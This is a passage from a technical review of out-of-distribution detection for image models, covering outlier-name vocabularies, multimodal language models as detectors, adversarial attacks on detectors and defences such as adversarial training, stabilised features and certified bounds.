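| 5,000 WordNet words | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| 500 EOE categories | 70.2% | 79.7% | 64.6% |
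| Siblings | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| Siblings and WordNet words | 58.8% | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| Correct outlier names (oracle) | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

All eight models did better with the siblings than with the WordNet words. The length of the list alone doesn't explain this, because doubling the number of WordNet words to 10,000 made seven of the eight models worse. With the siblings, SigLIP 2 did better on this benchmark than any of the 30 ImageNet classifiers, the best of which accepted 64.4% of the outliers.

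### A list that suits one test

The siblings work less well when the outliers are not siblings of known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 13 other outlier sets. The table shows the average FPR@95 of the eight models on some of them.

| Outlier set | WordNet words | Siblings | Both | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
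| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Average of all 13 sets | 47.2% | 58.3% | 46.8% | 16.1% (where available) |

The detector accepted 40.4% of the plants when given the sibling names, compared with 1.2% when given the WordNet words. ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so a list of things that resemble its classes probably names few plants. Using both lists gave the best average, but only by a small margin. With both lists, the error on NINCO was still 40.7%, more than twice the 16.9% that EVA02-L reached without any names.

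The wording of the request to the language model matters too. One of EOE's three prompts asks for "visually similar categories" that don't belong to the same primary group as the known classes. On the 358 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k that closely resemble a known class, this prompt gave an FPR@95 of 94.9%, worse than the 83.1% of MCM, which uses no extra names. This makes sense, because the prompt rules out animals like the tayra, which belongs to the same group as the weasel. On the other 297 images, the prompt lowered FPR@95 from 75.6% to 69.4%.

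*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses nearly the same wording but also shows the model an image of the known class, such as a husky. The image may improve the suggestions, but the instruction still steers the model away from suggesting other dog breeds.

Repeated requests can also produce lists of very different quality. With EOE's best prompt, the error on Fi-ImageNet-1k had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across 30 generated lists, compared with only 1.0 to 1.5 points for the siblings. A developer who generates a single EOE list could easily get one much better or worse than average.

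### Is vocabulary the bottleneck?

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current models represent images well enough to solve Fi-ImageNet-1k, and that the vocabulary is the limiting factor. With the models and formula unchanged, replacing the siblings with the correct names lowered the average error by about 45 points, and five of the eight models had errors below 10%. The features must therefore contain much of the information needed to separate these outliers from known classes. Li and colleagues' feature oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers, supports the same conclusion for ordinary backbones.

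However, the oracle vocabulary also has the advantage of being short and containing no wrong names. Each of its 522 entries describes at least one outlier in the test. A usable list would contain the right names among thousands of wrong ones, and some of those would draw known images away from their classes, as "tayra" did slightly with the weasel.

Another experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests this matters. They merged ten generated lists of siblings, which gave an average of 74 names per known class. Between 20 and 40 names per class, the error on Fi-ImageNet-1k stayed near 59%. With all the names it rose to 60.9%, although the full list must include every correct name in the shorter ones. So adding names doesn't always help, even when they come from the most useful source. On NINCO, though, going from 5 to 60 names per class lowered the error from 49.9% to 40.6%.

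The choice of images also favours the oracle, because Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only outliers that its annotators could name. Unfamiliar objects that experts can't name may be just as important to detect, but this kind of test can't include them because it requires a name for each outlier.

Representation still matters when the names are correct. With the same 522 names, CLIP ViT-B/16 accepted 33.6% of the outliers and SigLIP 2 accepted 6.0%. On ImageNet-OOD, from which known classes were removed by hand, the eight models still accepted an average of 17.0% of outliers with the correct names. Better vocabularies could help a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that they would be enough.

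### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and can name what an image shows, so it may not need a list of outliers. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. Each model received an image, the names of 200 ImageNet classes and the option "none of these classes", and was asked for a confidence in every option. The detector score was the highest confidence in a known class, after softmax. The table shows FPR@95 and AUROC.

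| Model | Usable answers | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 22.3% / 92.1% | 39.0% / 81.4% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 21.6% / 89.0% | 55.2% / 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 52.9% / 72.2% | 78.4% / 58.1% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 100% / 72.3% | 100% / 62.4% |
| OpenCLIP, for comparison | 100% | 62.3% / 85.3% | 71.5% / 78.4% |

GPT-4o and Gemini clearly beat OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, on NINCO. These results aren't comparable with those for EVA02-L, because the models considered only 200 known classes instead of 1,000. They also exclude all answers that broke the required format. For most of the proprietary models, the most common failure was not being able to identify the image, so many of the excluded cases may be difficult ones. A real system would have to decide what to do with them.

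InternVL2-76B's error of 100% comes largely from how it reports confidence. Most of its scores were either 0 or 100. If more than 5% of known images score 0, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images must be 0, which accepts every outlier too. The AUROC of 72.3% on NINCO shows that the scores still partly separated known images from outliers.

Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4o and two sizes of InternVL2 suggest names for each image, 20 for things that look similar and 20 for things that don't. They added these names to the options and asked again. Unlike in NegLabel and EOE, the names depend on the image. In one case, a model that had labelled a donut "bagel" changed its answer to "chocolate dipped donut", one of its own suggestions.

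The share of outliers assigned to something other than a known class rose from 83.9% to 96.0% with GPT-4o, and from 26.9% to 89.1% with InternVL2-26B, a smaller open model. Kim and colleagues also gave InternVL2-26B names that GPT-4o had suggested from the class list alone. On SSB-hard, those names lowered its FPR@95 from 94.3% to 85.7%, while names based on the image lowered it to 15.2%. These tests used only 5% of the benchmark, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

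The suggestions also led the models to reject some known images. For GPT-4o on NINCO, FPR@95 rose from 14.8% to 18.7%, but when the threshold accepted only 90% of known images, the error fell from 8.6% to 0.5%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a small group of known images with poor labels, for which the model suggested a better name. Rejecting an image is excusable when its label is wrong, but in other cases the labelled object was present alongside something else, and a detector should have accepted the image.

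More recent work shows that a free answer is hard to use as a detector because a model may give an unlisted name even when the image shows a known class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and told them to choose one. The models sometimes gave a name that wasn't on the list, and many of these answers were for images of known classes. When Kisel and colleagues replaced each off-list answer with the most similar class name, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.4% for GPT-4o, from 71.4% to 74.4% for Qwen3-VL, and from 52.8% to 62.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. Their accuracy measure counts any answer as correct when an image shows no known class, so the whole gain comes from images that do show one.

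An explicit option to reject the list avoids some of this confusion. Rozumnyi and colleagues included one when they prompted GPT-5.4 for the descriptions their annotators used, and asked for a specific name whenever nothing on the list fitted.

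## How do small changes to an image fool a pretrained detector?

The benchmarks described so far mostly use unaltered images. An attacker can also alter an outlier so that the detector accepts it, using the detector itself to choose the changes. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with traffic signs. An attacker slightly alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. An attacker can also alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system doesn't react to it.

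### Following the gradient

A score computed by a neural network usually has a gradient with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

A common way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy described in 2014. Attackers often repeat it in small steps of size $\eta$:

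$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x S(x_t)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker changes each colour value by $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the score. After enough steps, a giraffe photograph may score above the threshold $\lambda$ and pass as a known class. Changing the values in the opposite direction lowers the score, so that the detector rejects a photograph of a zebra.

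The attacker also sets a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single value. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes steps like these and pulls back any value that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$.

Chen and colleagues found that ten attack steps within a perturbation budget of 1/255 were enough to break several older detectors. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, the false positive rate rose by as much as 95.5 percentage points.

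### Why tiny changes are enough

An idealised score shows why such small changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values. Suppose the score adds up all these values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and that the values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25. The score's own standard deviation is then

$$0.25\times\sqrt{442{,}368}\approx 166$$

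An attacker who moves every value by 1/255 in the direction of its weight shifts the score by

$$\frac{442{,}368}{255}\approx 1{,}735$$

That is more than ten standard deviations. If known images scored three standard deviations above outliers on average, AUROC would be about 98% before the attack and practically zero after it. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 2.6, because roughly half would raise it and half would lower it, mostly canceling out.

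If each of the $n$ values has standard deviation $\sigma$, the attack moves the score by $(\varepsilon/\sigma)\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. This shift grows with $n$ because the attacker's changes all add up, while natural variations partly cancel out.

Real images and networks differ from this model. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so their variations don't cancel out the way independent noise would. Networks also aren't linear, so the gradient changes with the image and the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

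### Attacking the detectors of 2021

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested the kind of detector that had nearly closed the CIFAR gap a year earlier, a large pretrained Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The model takes images enlarged to 384 by 384 pixels. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images over 30 steps to make them look in-distribution, then compared their scores with those of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. The table shows AUROC before the attack and with changes of at most 1/255. It also includes a CLIP detector given the names of both the known and the outlier classes, and a far-OOD test with house numbers.

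| Detector | Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | below 10% |
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | House numbers | 97.2% | 43.2% |

**Where AUROC fell below 50%, the detector usually rated altered outliers as more normal than known images.** With CLIP, it rated an altered outlier as more normal than a random known image more than 90% of the time. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't help, because it would then misclassify unaltered images, and the attacker could reverse the attack too.

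In one example, an attack lowered the Mahalanobis distance of an airplane image from about 2,800, which is typical of outliers, to about 600, below the typical distance of about 1,000 for known images. Fort also raised the distance of an image of a crab, a known class, from about 1,000 to about 2,800.

The house numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images before the attack but no easier afterwards. A detector's performance on unaltered outliers, even obvious ones, is therefore a poor guide to its performance on altered ones.

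The relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust, perhaps because it subtracts the distance to the background. A change that shifts both distances equally doesn't affect the score, so fewer changes are useful to an attacker. Its advantage over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was about 31 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 9 on house numbers.

### Image resolution and averaging

Fort's main attack altered the enlarged images. An attacker who could alter only the original CIFAR images would have far fewer values to change (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072). Fort tested this restricted attack on 32 images by computing the gradient through the enlargement step. With the same budget of 1/255, AUROC fell only from 98.0% to 93.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 97.1% to 90.1% for the relative version.

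The idealised score also predicts a much weaker attack on small images. For an image with 3,072 values, the attack shifts the score by 0.87 standard deviations instead of 10.4, which would lower an AUROC of 98.0% to about 92%. This is close to Fort's 93.1%, but the match is probably luck, since the same calculation predicts an AUROC near zero for the enlarged images, where the measured AUROC was 41.3%.

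This protection is of limited use for ordinary photographs, which often have hundreds of thousands of values or more. Shrinking them that far would discard details needed for near-OOD detection.

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks, a Vision Transformer and a hybrid with a convolutional first stage, and attacked the average directly. Both networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows AUROC at 1/255. Before the attack, AUROC was between 96.9% and 97.9% for all six combinations.

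| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 56.1% | 69.8% |
| Hybrid | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Average of both | 68.7% | 78.6% |

Averaging two networks also helps in the idealised model. If their weights are unrelated and each weight is +1 or −1, about half of them cancel. This halves the shift an attacker can cause but reduces the score's natural spread by only about 30%, so the attack moves the score by about 7 standard deviations instead of 10. Real networks trained on the same images probably share some weaknesses, which would reduce the benefit. Even the best combination ordered about 21% of pairs wrongly under attack, up from about 2%.

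With only 128 altered images, each AUROC could have a standard error of up to about 4 points, which is far too small to explain the large drops. But the resolution test used only 32 images, so the small difference between its two Mahalanobis scores may be due to chance.

The attack was simple. Fort chose the step size of 0.0003 arbitrarily, and at that size it takes only about 13 steps to reach a change of 1/255. He interpolated between steps to get the scores at 1/255, so the attack was not optimized for that budget. A stronger attack with the same access could lower the scores further. The AUROCs measured under this attack, such as 71.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, are therefore upper limits on these detectors' robustness to an attacker with full access.

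### Factory inspection with DINOv2

Newer backbones have the same weakness. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked a manufacturing-defect detector that uses a small, frozen DINOv2 network. The detector needs only one to eight pictures of normal products. It divides a new picture into about a thousand patches, measures how far each patch's features are from those of the nearest patch in the normal pictures, and averages the largest 1% of these distances.

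This detector is awkward to attack with gradients because a small change to the image can change which normal patch is nearest. So Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distances from the features, using 50 additional pictures of normal products. Its predictions ranked patches much as the real distances did, with a correlation above 0.85 for every type of product. They followed this network's gradient for 20 steps to alter the pictures, then scored the altered pictures with the real detector.

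On three collections of product photographs, AUROC for finding defective products fell from 75–98% to 21–34% under attack. More normal pictures barely helped. On MVTec-AD, the best known of the three, going from one normal picture to eight raised AUROC on unaltered images from 96.5% to 98.0%, but AUROC under attack stayed between 21% and 26%.

These results show that a detector can be attacked even if it has no convenient gradient of its own. They don't show that DINOv2 is more fragile than Fort's networks, because the perturbation budget was 8/255, eight times his, and the attack altered normal products as well as defective ones.

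### Attacks aimed at the classifier

An attacker may try to fool only the classifier and ignore the detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 detectors would flag images of known classes altered in this way. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with the altered images counted as outliers. The PGD attack had a budget of 4/255. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier switch to another class.

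| Score | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 65.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 49.2% |

PGD keeps changing the image after the classifier has switched to a wrong class. This can make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer than it usually is in right ones, so MSP and energy score the altered images as very normal. The Mahalanobis score flags nearly all of them, presumably because their features end up far from every class centre. But the Mahalanobis score does no better than chance against DeepFool, which stops as soon as the class changes.

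The near-perfect result against PGD doesn't show that the Mahalanobis score is robust, because the attack didn't optimize for a small Mahalanobis distance. Fort's results show how easily an attacker can reduce that distance.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag these images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered image of a known class is still in-distribution, so a detector of new classes should accept it. A failure detector should reject it. Lorenz and colleagues treat the change as a covariate shift and want detectors to flag it.

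### Changes that aren't pixel noise

An attacker can also rotate an image, change its colours or generate a new one. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) looked for such changes that fool detectors. They describe each change by a short list of numbers $z$, from which a function $g(z)$ produces the image. Five numbers control rotation, position, size and slant, and four control brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In another version, 64 numbers control an image generator trained on the outliers.

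They then define an adversarial distribution, which gives more probability to images that the detector considers normal:

$$p(z)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{S(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

The search, which needs the detector's scores but no gradients, starts from some $z$ and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the score, and accepts a change that lowers the score by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$. With $T=1$ and scores scaled to a standard deviation of one, it accepts a fall of one standard deviation about 37% of the time. Accepting some falls helps the search escape from images that score only slightly higher than their neighbours. After 2,000 steps, Yoon and colleagues keep the image with the highest score.

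The table shows AUROC for some detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the outliers. ATOM trains on outliers with adversarial pixel changes, and CSI learns from transformed versions of the known images. The pixel attack had a budget of about 2.6/255 and also used only scores.

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Rotation, size, etc. | Colour | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
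| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

All four detectors looked almost perfect on unaltered images, but they have different weaknesses. The Mahalanobis detector tended to accept pink and cyan images. ATOM withstood the pixel changes but not the generated images, so resistance to one kind of change doesn't guarantee resistance to another. CSI handled rotation and colour changes well, probably because its training included similar transformations.

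Each search keeps only the image that best fools the detector, so these figures measure worst-case failures. Ordinary variation in house numbers would cause far fewer errors. The detectors were small networks built for CIFAR-10. A large pretrained backbone was trained on many more colours and viewpoints, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would protect it.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

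Gradient attacks require access to a network, but an attacker can compute the changes on one network and use the altered image against another. Yoon and colleagues found that images made to fool one of the small CIFAR-10 detectors often fooled others of similar design. When two detectors had very different designs, such as outlier exposure and CSI, each detected the images on which the other did worst.

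Large pretrained models share more weaknesses than this might suggest. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, attacked the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG, a model trained on loosely labelled images. To make a detector reject a known image $x$, they looked for a small change $\delta$ that moves its features $f(x)$ as far as possible from where they started:

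$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\!\left(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\right)$$

The attacker doesn't need to know the list of classes or the detector's score. The table shows the share of known images that CLIP detectors using MCM rejected under an attack with a budget of 16/255. Without an attack, the share would be 5%. The unseen models are the other CLIP models in a group of eight.

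| Attack computed on | Tested on | 20 ImageNet classes | 100 ImageNet classes | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large CLIP model | Same model | 99.3% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| One large CLIP model | Unseen models | 76.8% | 54.5% | 89.8% |
| Large and small CLIP models | Unseen models | 87.7% | 66.6% | 96.2% |

Random noise of the same strength had very little effect, as the idealised calculation suggests. Attacks on unseen models often needed about twice the budget to do as much damage as attacks on a known model.

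The attack also worked on models pretrained differently from those used to compute it. On the pet photographs, changes computed on the two CLIP models made linear-probe detectors reject 79.2% of known images when built on DINOv2 and 91.5% when built on SWAG. Adding a smaller DINOv2 model to the attack raised the rejection rate for the larger DINOv2 to 95.5%. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that these models represent images in partly similar ways, although they learned from different kinds of data.

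To get outliers accepted, they started from random noise and changed it so that its features moved towards those of a known class's name, using the same two CLIP models. A detector built on one of those models accepted all of the images. A detector built on an OpenAI CLIP model that the attack had not used accepted 69.4% of them when the known classes were pets and 82.6% when they were 20 ImageNet classes. They left tests on natural photographs for later work, so these results don't show how often an altered photograph of a giraffe would fool a detector whose model the attack had not used.

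An attacker may not need to compute a new change for every image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) created a single pattern that can be added to any image. They used a pool of 64 CLIP encoders and at each step favoured 16 that the pattern did not yet fool well. With a budget of 12/255, the pattern reduced the zero-shot accuracy of nine unseen CLIP encoders by an average of 75.6%, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would fall to about 20%. Patterns made with one encoder reduced accuracy by 48.4%, and those made with a pool of 16 by 69.2%.

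Huang and colleagues tested classification, so their result is only indirect evidence about detectors. A detector that uses the same CLIP features would probably also make more errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would reject known images, accept outliers or both. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which proposes a defence, still describes CLIP as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

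Developers could try to protect a detector by keeping its details secret. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested this idea on the related task of detecting AI-made or manipulated images, using 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better when the two detectors shared a backbone or training data, and a detector that resisted attacks computed on one model could still fail against attacks computed on another. Secrecy is therefore weak protection, especially for a detector built on a popular public backbone, because an attacker can guess the backbone or compute the image changes on several likely ones at once.

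## Can detectors be made to withstand such changes?

If secrecy offers little protection, a detector has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Weaker attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, especially if the defence only makes the gradient hard to follow. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences for classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. They got around six of the seven completely and the other in part.

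The result also depends on which images the attacker may alter. Suppose known images score three standard deviations above outliers on average, and an attack can shift any score by one standard deviation. AUROC is 98% without an attack, 92% if the attacker raises the outliers' scores, and 76% if the attacker also lowers the scores of known images.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training attacks the network during training, so that it learns to handle altered images. Chen and colleagues combined this with outlier exposure in a method called ALOE. For every image, ALOE looks for the change within the budget that raises the training loss most, then trains on the altered image:

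$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5. The table shows AUROC before and after an attack on both known images and outliers, with a budget of 1/255. Each value is an average over six far-OOD sets, including house numbers, textures and scenes.

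| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Altered known images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Altered known images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

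On clean data, ALOE performed almost as well as ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 but four points worse on CIFAR-100. Although it scored 91.3% under attack, it still made many errors, with FPR@95 rising from 5.5% to 54.0%.

The same group's ATOM (2021) picks the example outliers that are hardest for the current detector and trains on altered versions of them, but leaves the known images unaltered.

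### Generating near outliers

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue that the outliers used in adversarial training should be varied and close to the known data. They illustrate this with normal distributions. Suppose the known data are centred at 0 and the outliers at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred at 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the detector accepts 6.7% of altered outliers. If they are centred at 8, the boundary moves to 4 and the detector accepts 69%. Variety matters because training on outliers from one side of the known data does not prepare the detector for outliers on the other side.

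RODEO creates suitable examples in four steps:

1. It finds words close in meaning to each known class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and removes those that are too similar. It also adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
2. It adds noise to a picture of the known class. A diffusion model then removes the noise while CLIP steers the picture towards one of the new descriptions.
3. It discards pictures that still match the known class too well, again according to CLIP.
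4. It adversarially trains a classifier on the known and generated pictures, with one extra output for outliers. That output provides the detector score.

The generated pictures help most when no existing collection resembles the known data. When the known data was one CIFAR-10 class, they gave an AUROC under attack of 70.2%, barely above the 69.3% from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For head CT scans, they raised the AUROC under attack from 1.3% to 68.6%.

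### A larger budget and nearer outliers

In 2022, Mohammad Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested earlier defences against attacks that altered both known images and outliers, with perturbation budgets of up to 8/255. Almost all the defences did worse than chance. The group proposed ATD, which adversarially trains a detector on the features of a network that already resists attacks.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) later repeated such a test on several defences and added its own, AROS. The attack took 1,000 steps and altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet-1K. Each cell shows AUROC on clean and attacked images.

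| Defence | Near: CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | Near: CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 | Far: CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | Far: CIFAR-10 vs. LSUN scenes | Far: ImageNet-1K vs. iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 2.0% | 89.2% / 4.7% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 83.6% / 10.5% |
| ALOE | 78.8% / 16.1% | 43.6% / 1.3% | 83.5% / 26.6% | 98.7% / 50.7% | 78.9% / 19.4% |
| ATD | 82.0% / 37.1% | 57.5% / 12.1% | 87.9% / 39.0% | 96.0% / 68.1% | 72.5% / 12.6% |
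| RODEO | 75.6% / 37.8% | 61.5% / 29.0% | 83.0% / 38.2% | 99.0% / 85.1% | 72.7% / 15.0% |
| AROS | 88.2% / 80.1% | 74.3% / 67.0% | 93.0% / 86.4% | 90.6% / 82.4% | 84.6% / 75.3% |

ATOM's AUROC on house numbers under attack is 4.7% here. It was 99.2% in the test by Yoon and colleagues, which used a weaker attack that altered only the outliers and used no gradients. RODEO scores higher than AROS on the scenes but only 37.8% when the outliers come from CIFAR-100. Averaging over many outlier sets hides such differences between them. RODEO's original test used CIFAR-10 as the known data and combined CIFAR-100 with digits, flowers, scenes and other sets as outliers. RODEO's AUROC there was 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% under attack, and ATD's was 94.3% and 69.1%.

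The exact figures may be unreliable. Mirzaei and Mathis list identical LSUN results for ALOE and ATD whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the known data, which looks like a copying error. ALOE's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 averages 5.0% in the RODEO experiments but ranges from 16.1% to 50.7% across the outlier sets in the later experiments, although both used the same budget and number of steps.

### Stabilising the features

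AROS starts with a classifier adversarially trained only on known images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from its low-density regions, so it needs no outlier images. A further layer moves the features $z$ for a fixed time according to the differential equation $dz/dt=h(z)$, and a final layer then separates known data from outliers.

The aim is to make both groups settle at stable resting points, where $h(z)=0$ and small disturbances die out. A one-dimensional example is

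$$\frac{dz}{dt}=z-z^3$$

The points 1 and −1 are stable, and in this example 1 stands for "known" and −1 for "outlier". An outlier that starts at −0.3 ends up near −1, even if an attacker first moves it to −0.1. But if the attacker moves it to 0.1, it ends up near 1 and passes as known. Stability therefore removes the effect of small disturbances but does not protect the detector once an attacker has pushed the features across the boundary.

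With many features, a resting point is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ has a negative real part. AROS adds terms to the training loss that favour this condition, but they don't guarantee it for new images. They also don't limit how far an attacker can move the features before this layer. AROS is based on stability theorems, but it doesn't provide a certificate for any particular image.

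When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the stability terms with an ordinary loss, AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. The terms clearly matter, but they could help in two ways. If nearby starting points all end up in almost the same place, the final score hardly changes with the image, which is the intended protection. But this also gives a gradient-based attack little gradient to follow, so the attack may have missed changes that would fool the detector.

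AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, lowered AUROC only slightly further, to 78.9%, which is somewhat reassuring. Adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that adapts its search to the images but was not designed specifically against AROS, lowered it to 76.4%. A more direct test would attack the features before they enter the stabilising layer.

AROS also does much worse than large pretrained models on unaltered near outliers. Its clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 was 74.3%, compared with 96.2% for the fine-tuned Vision Transformer of 2021 and 77.1% for MSP on a small network in 2020.

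### Certified bounds

A successful attack shows that a detector is weak, but a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that the detector's score stays within a limit for every change up to a set size.

GOOD, which Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, calculates such limits layer by layer. Suppose an attacker can move one input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. If a unit in the network computes three times the first minus twice the second, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.6. GOOD uses this range to calculate the ranges in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the classifier's confidence. It trains the network to keep the upper limit on confidence low for example outliers. The ranges tend to widen with each layer because the calculation ignores how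 the inputs depend on one another, so the method is hard to apply to very deep networks.

ProoD, a later method by the same three researchers, certifies only a small separate network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is known. It combines this with the class probabilities $p_k(x)$ of an ordinary classifier:

$$\hat p_k(x)=q(x)\,p_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If $q$ can't exceed $u$ for any allowed change, the highest class probability can't exceed $u+(1-u)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $u=0.1$, the limit is 19%, even if an attacker can easily fool the ordinary classifier. Comparing the scores of unaltered known images with the upper limits for outliers gives a lower bound on the AUROC under any allowed change to the outliers.

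The certificate doesn't make the small network better at recognising outliers. If that network assigns a fur seal a probability near one of being known, $u$ is also close to one and the limit is useless. These upper limits also don't stop an attacker from getting known images rejected.

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks. It averages a score between 0 and 1 over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the smoothed score is $g$, a change of Euclidean length $r$ can raise it to at most

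$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take an outlier with $g=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.25$. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 1/255 gives $r=0.22$, and the limit is 51%. For an image of 384 by 384 pixels, $r=2.6$ and the limit is practically 100%. More noise would tighten the bound, but it would also obscure details that separate near outliers from known classes.

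### Defending a frozen backbone

Adversarial training of a large backbone takes a lot of computation. A training step that includes a ten-step attack needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Khan and Krawczyk avoided this for their factory-inspection detector by leaving DINOv2 unchanged and adding two defences around it.

An attack fits its changes to DINOv2's fixed grid of patches. The first defence therefore scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median distance at each position. The second defence is a small network trained to restore altered features to their original values, using noisy and attacked versions of the few normal images the detector already has.

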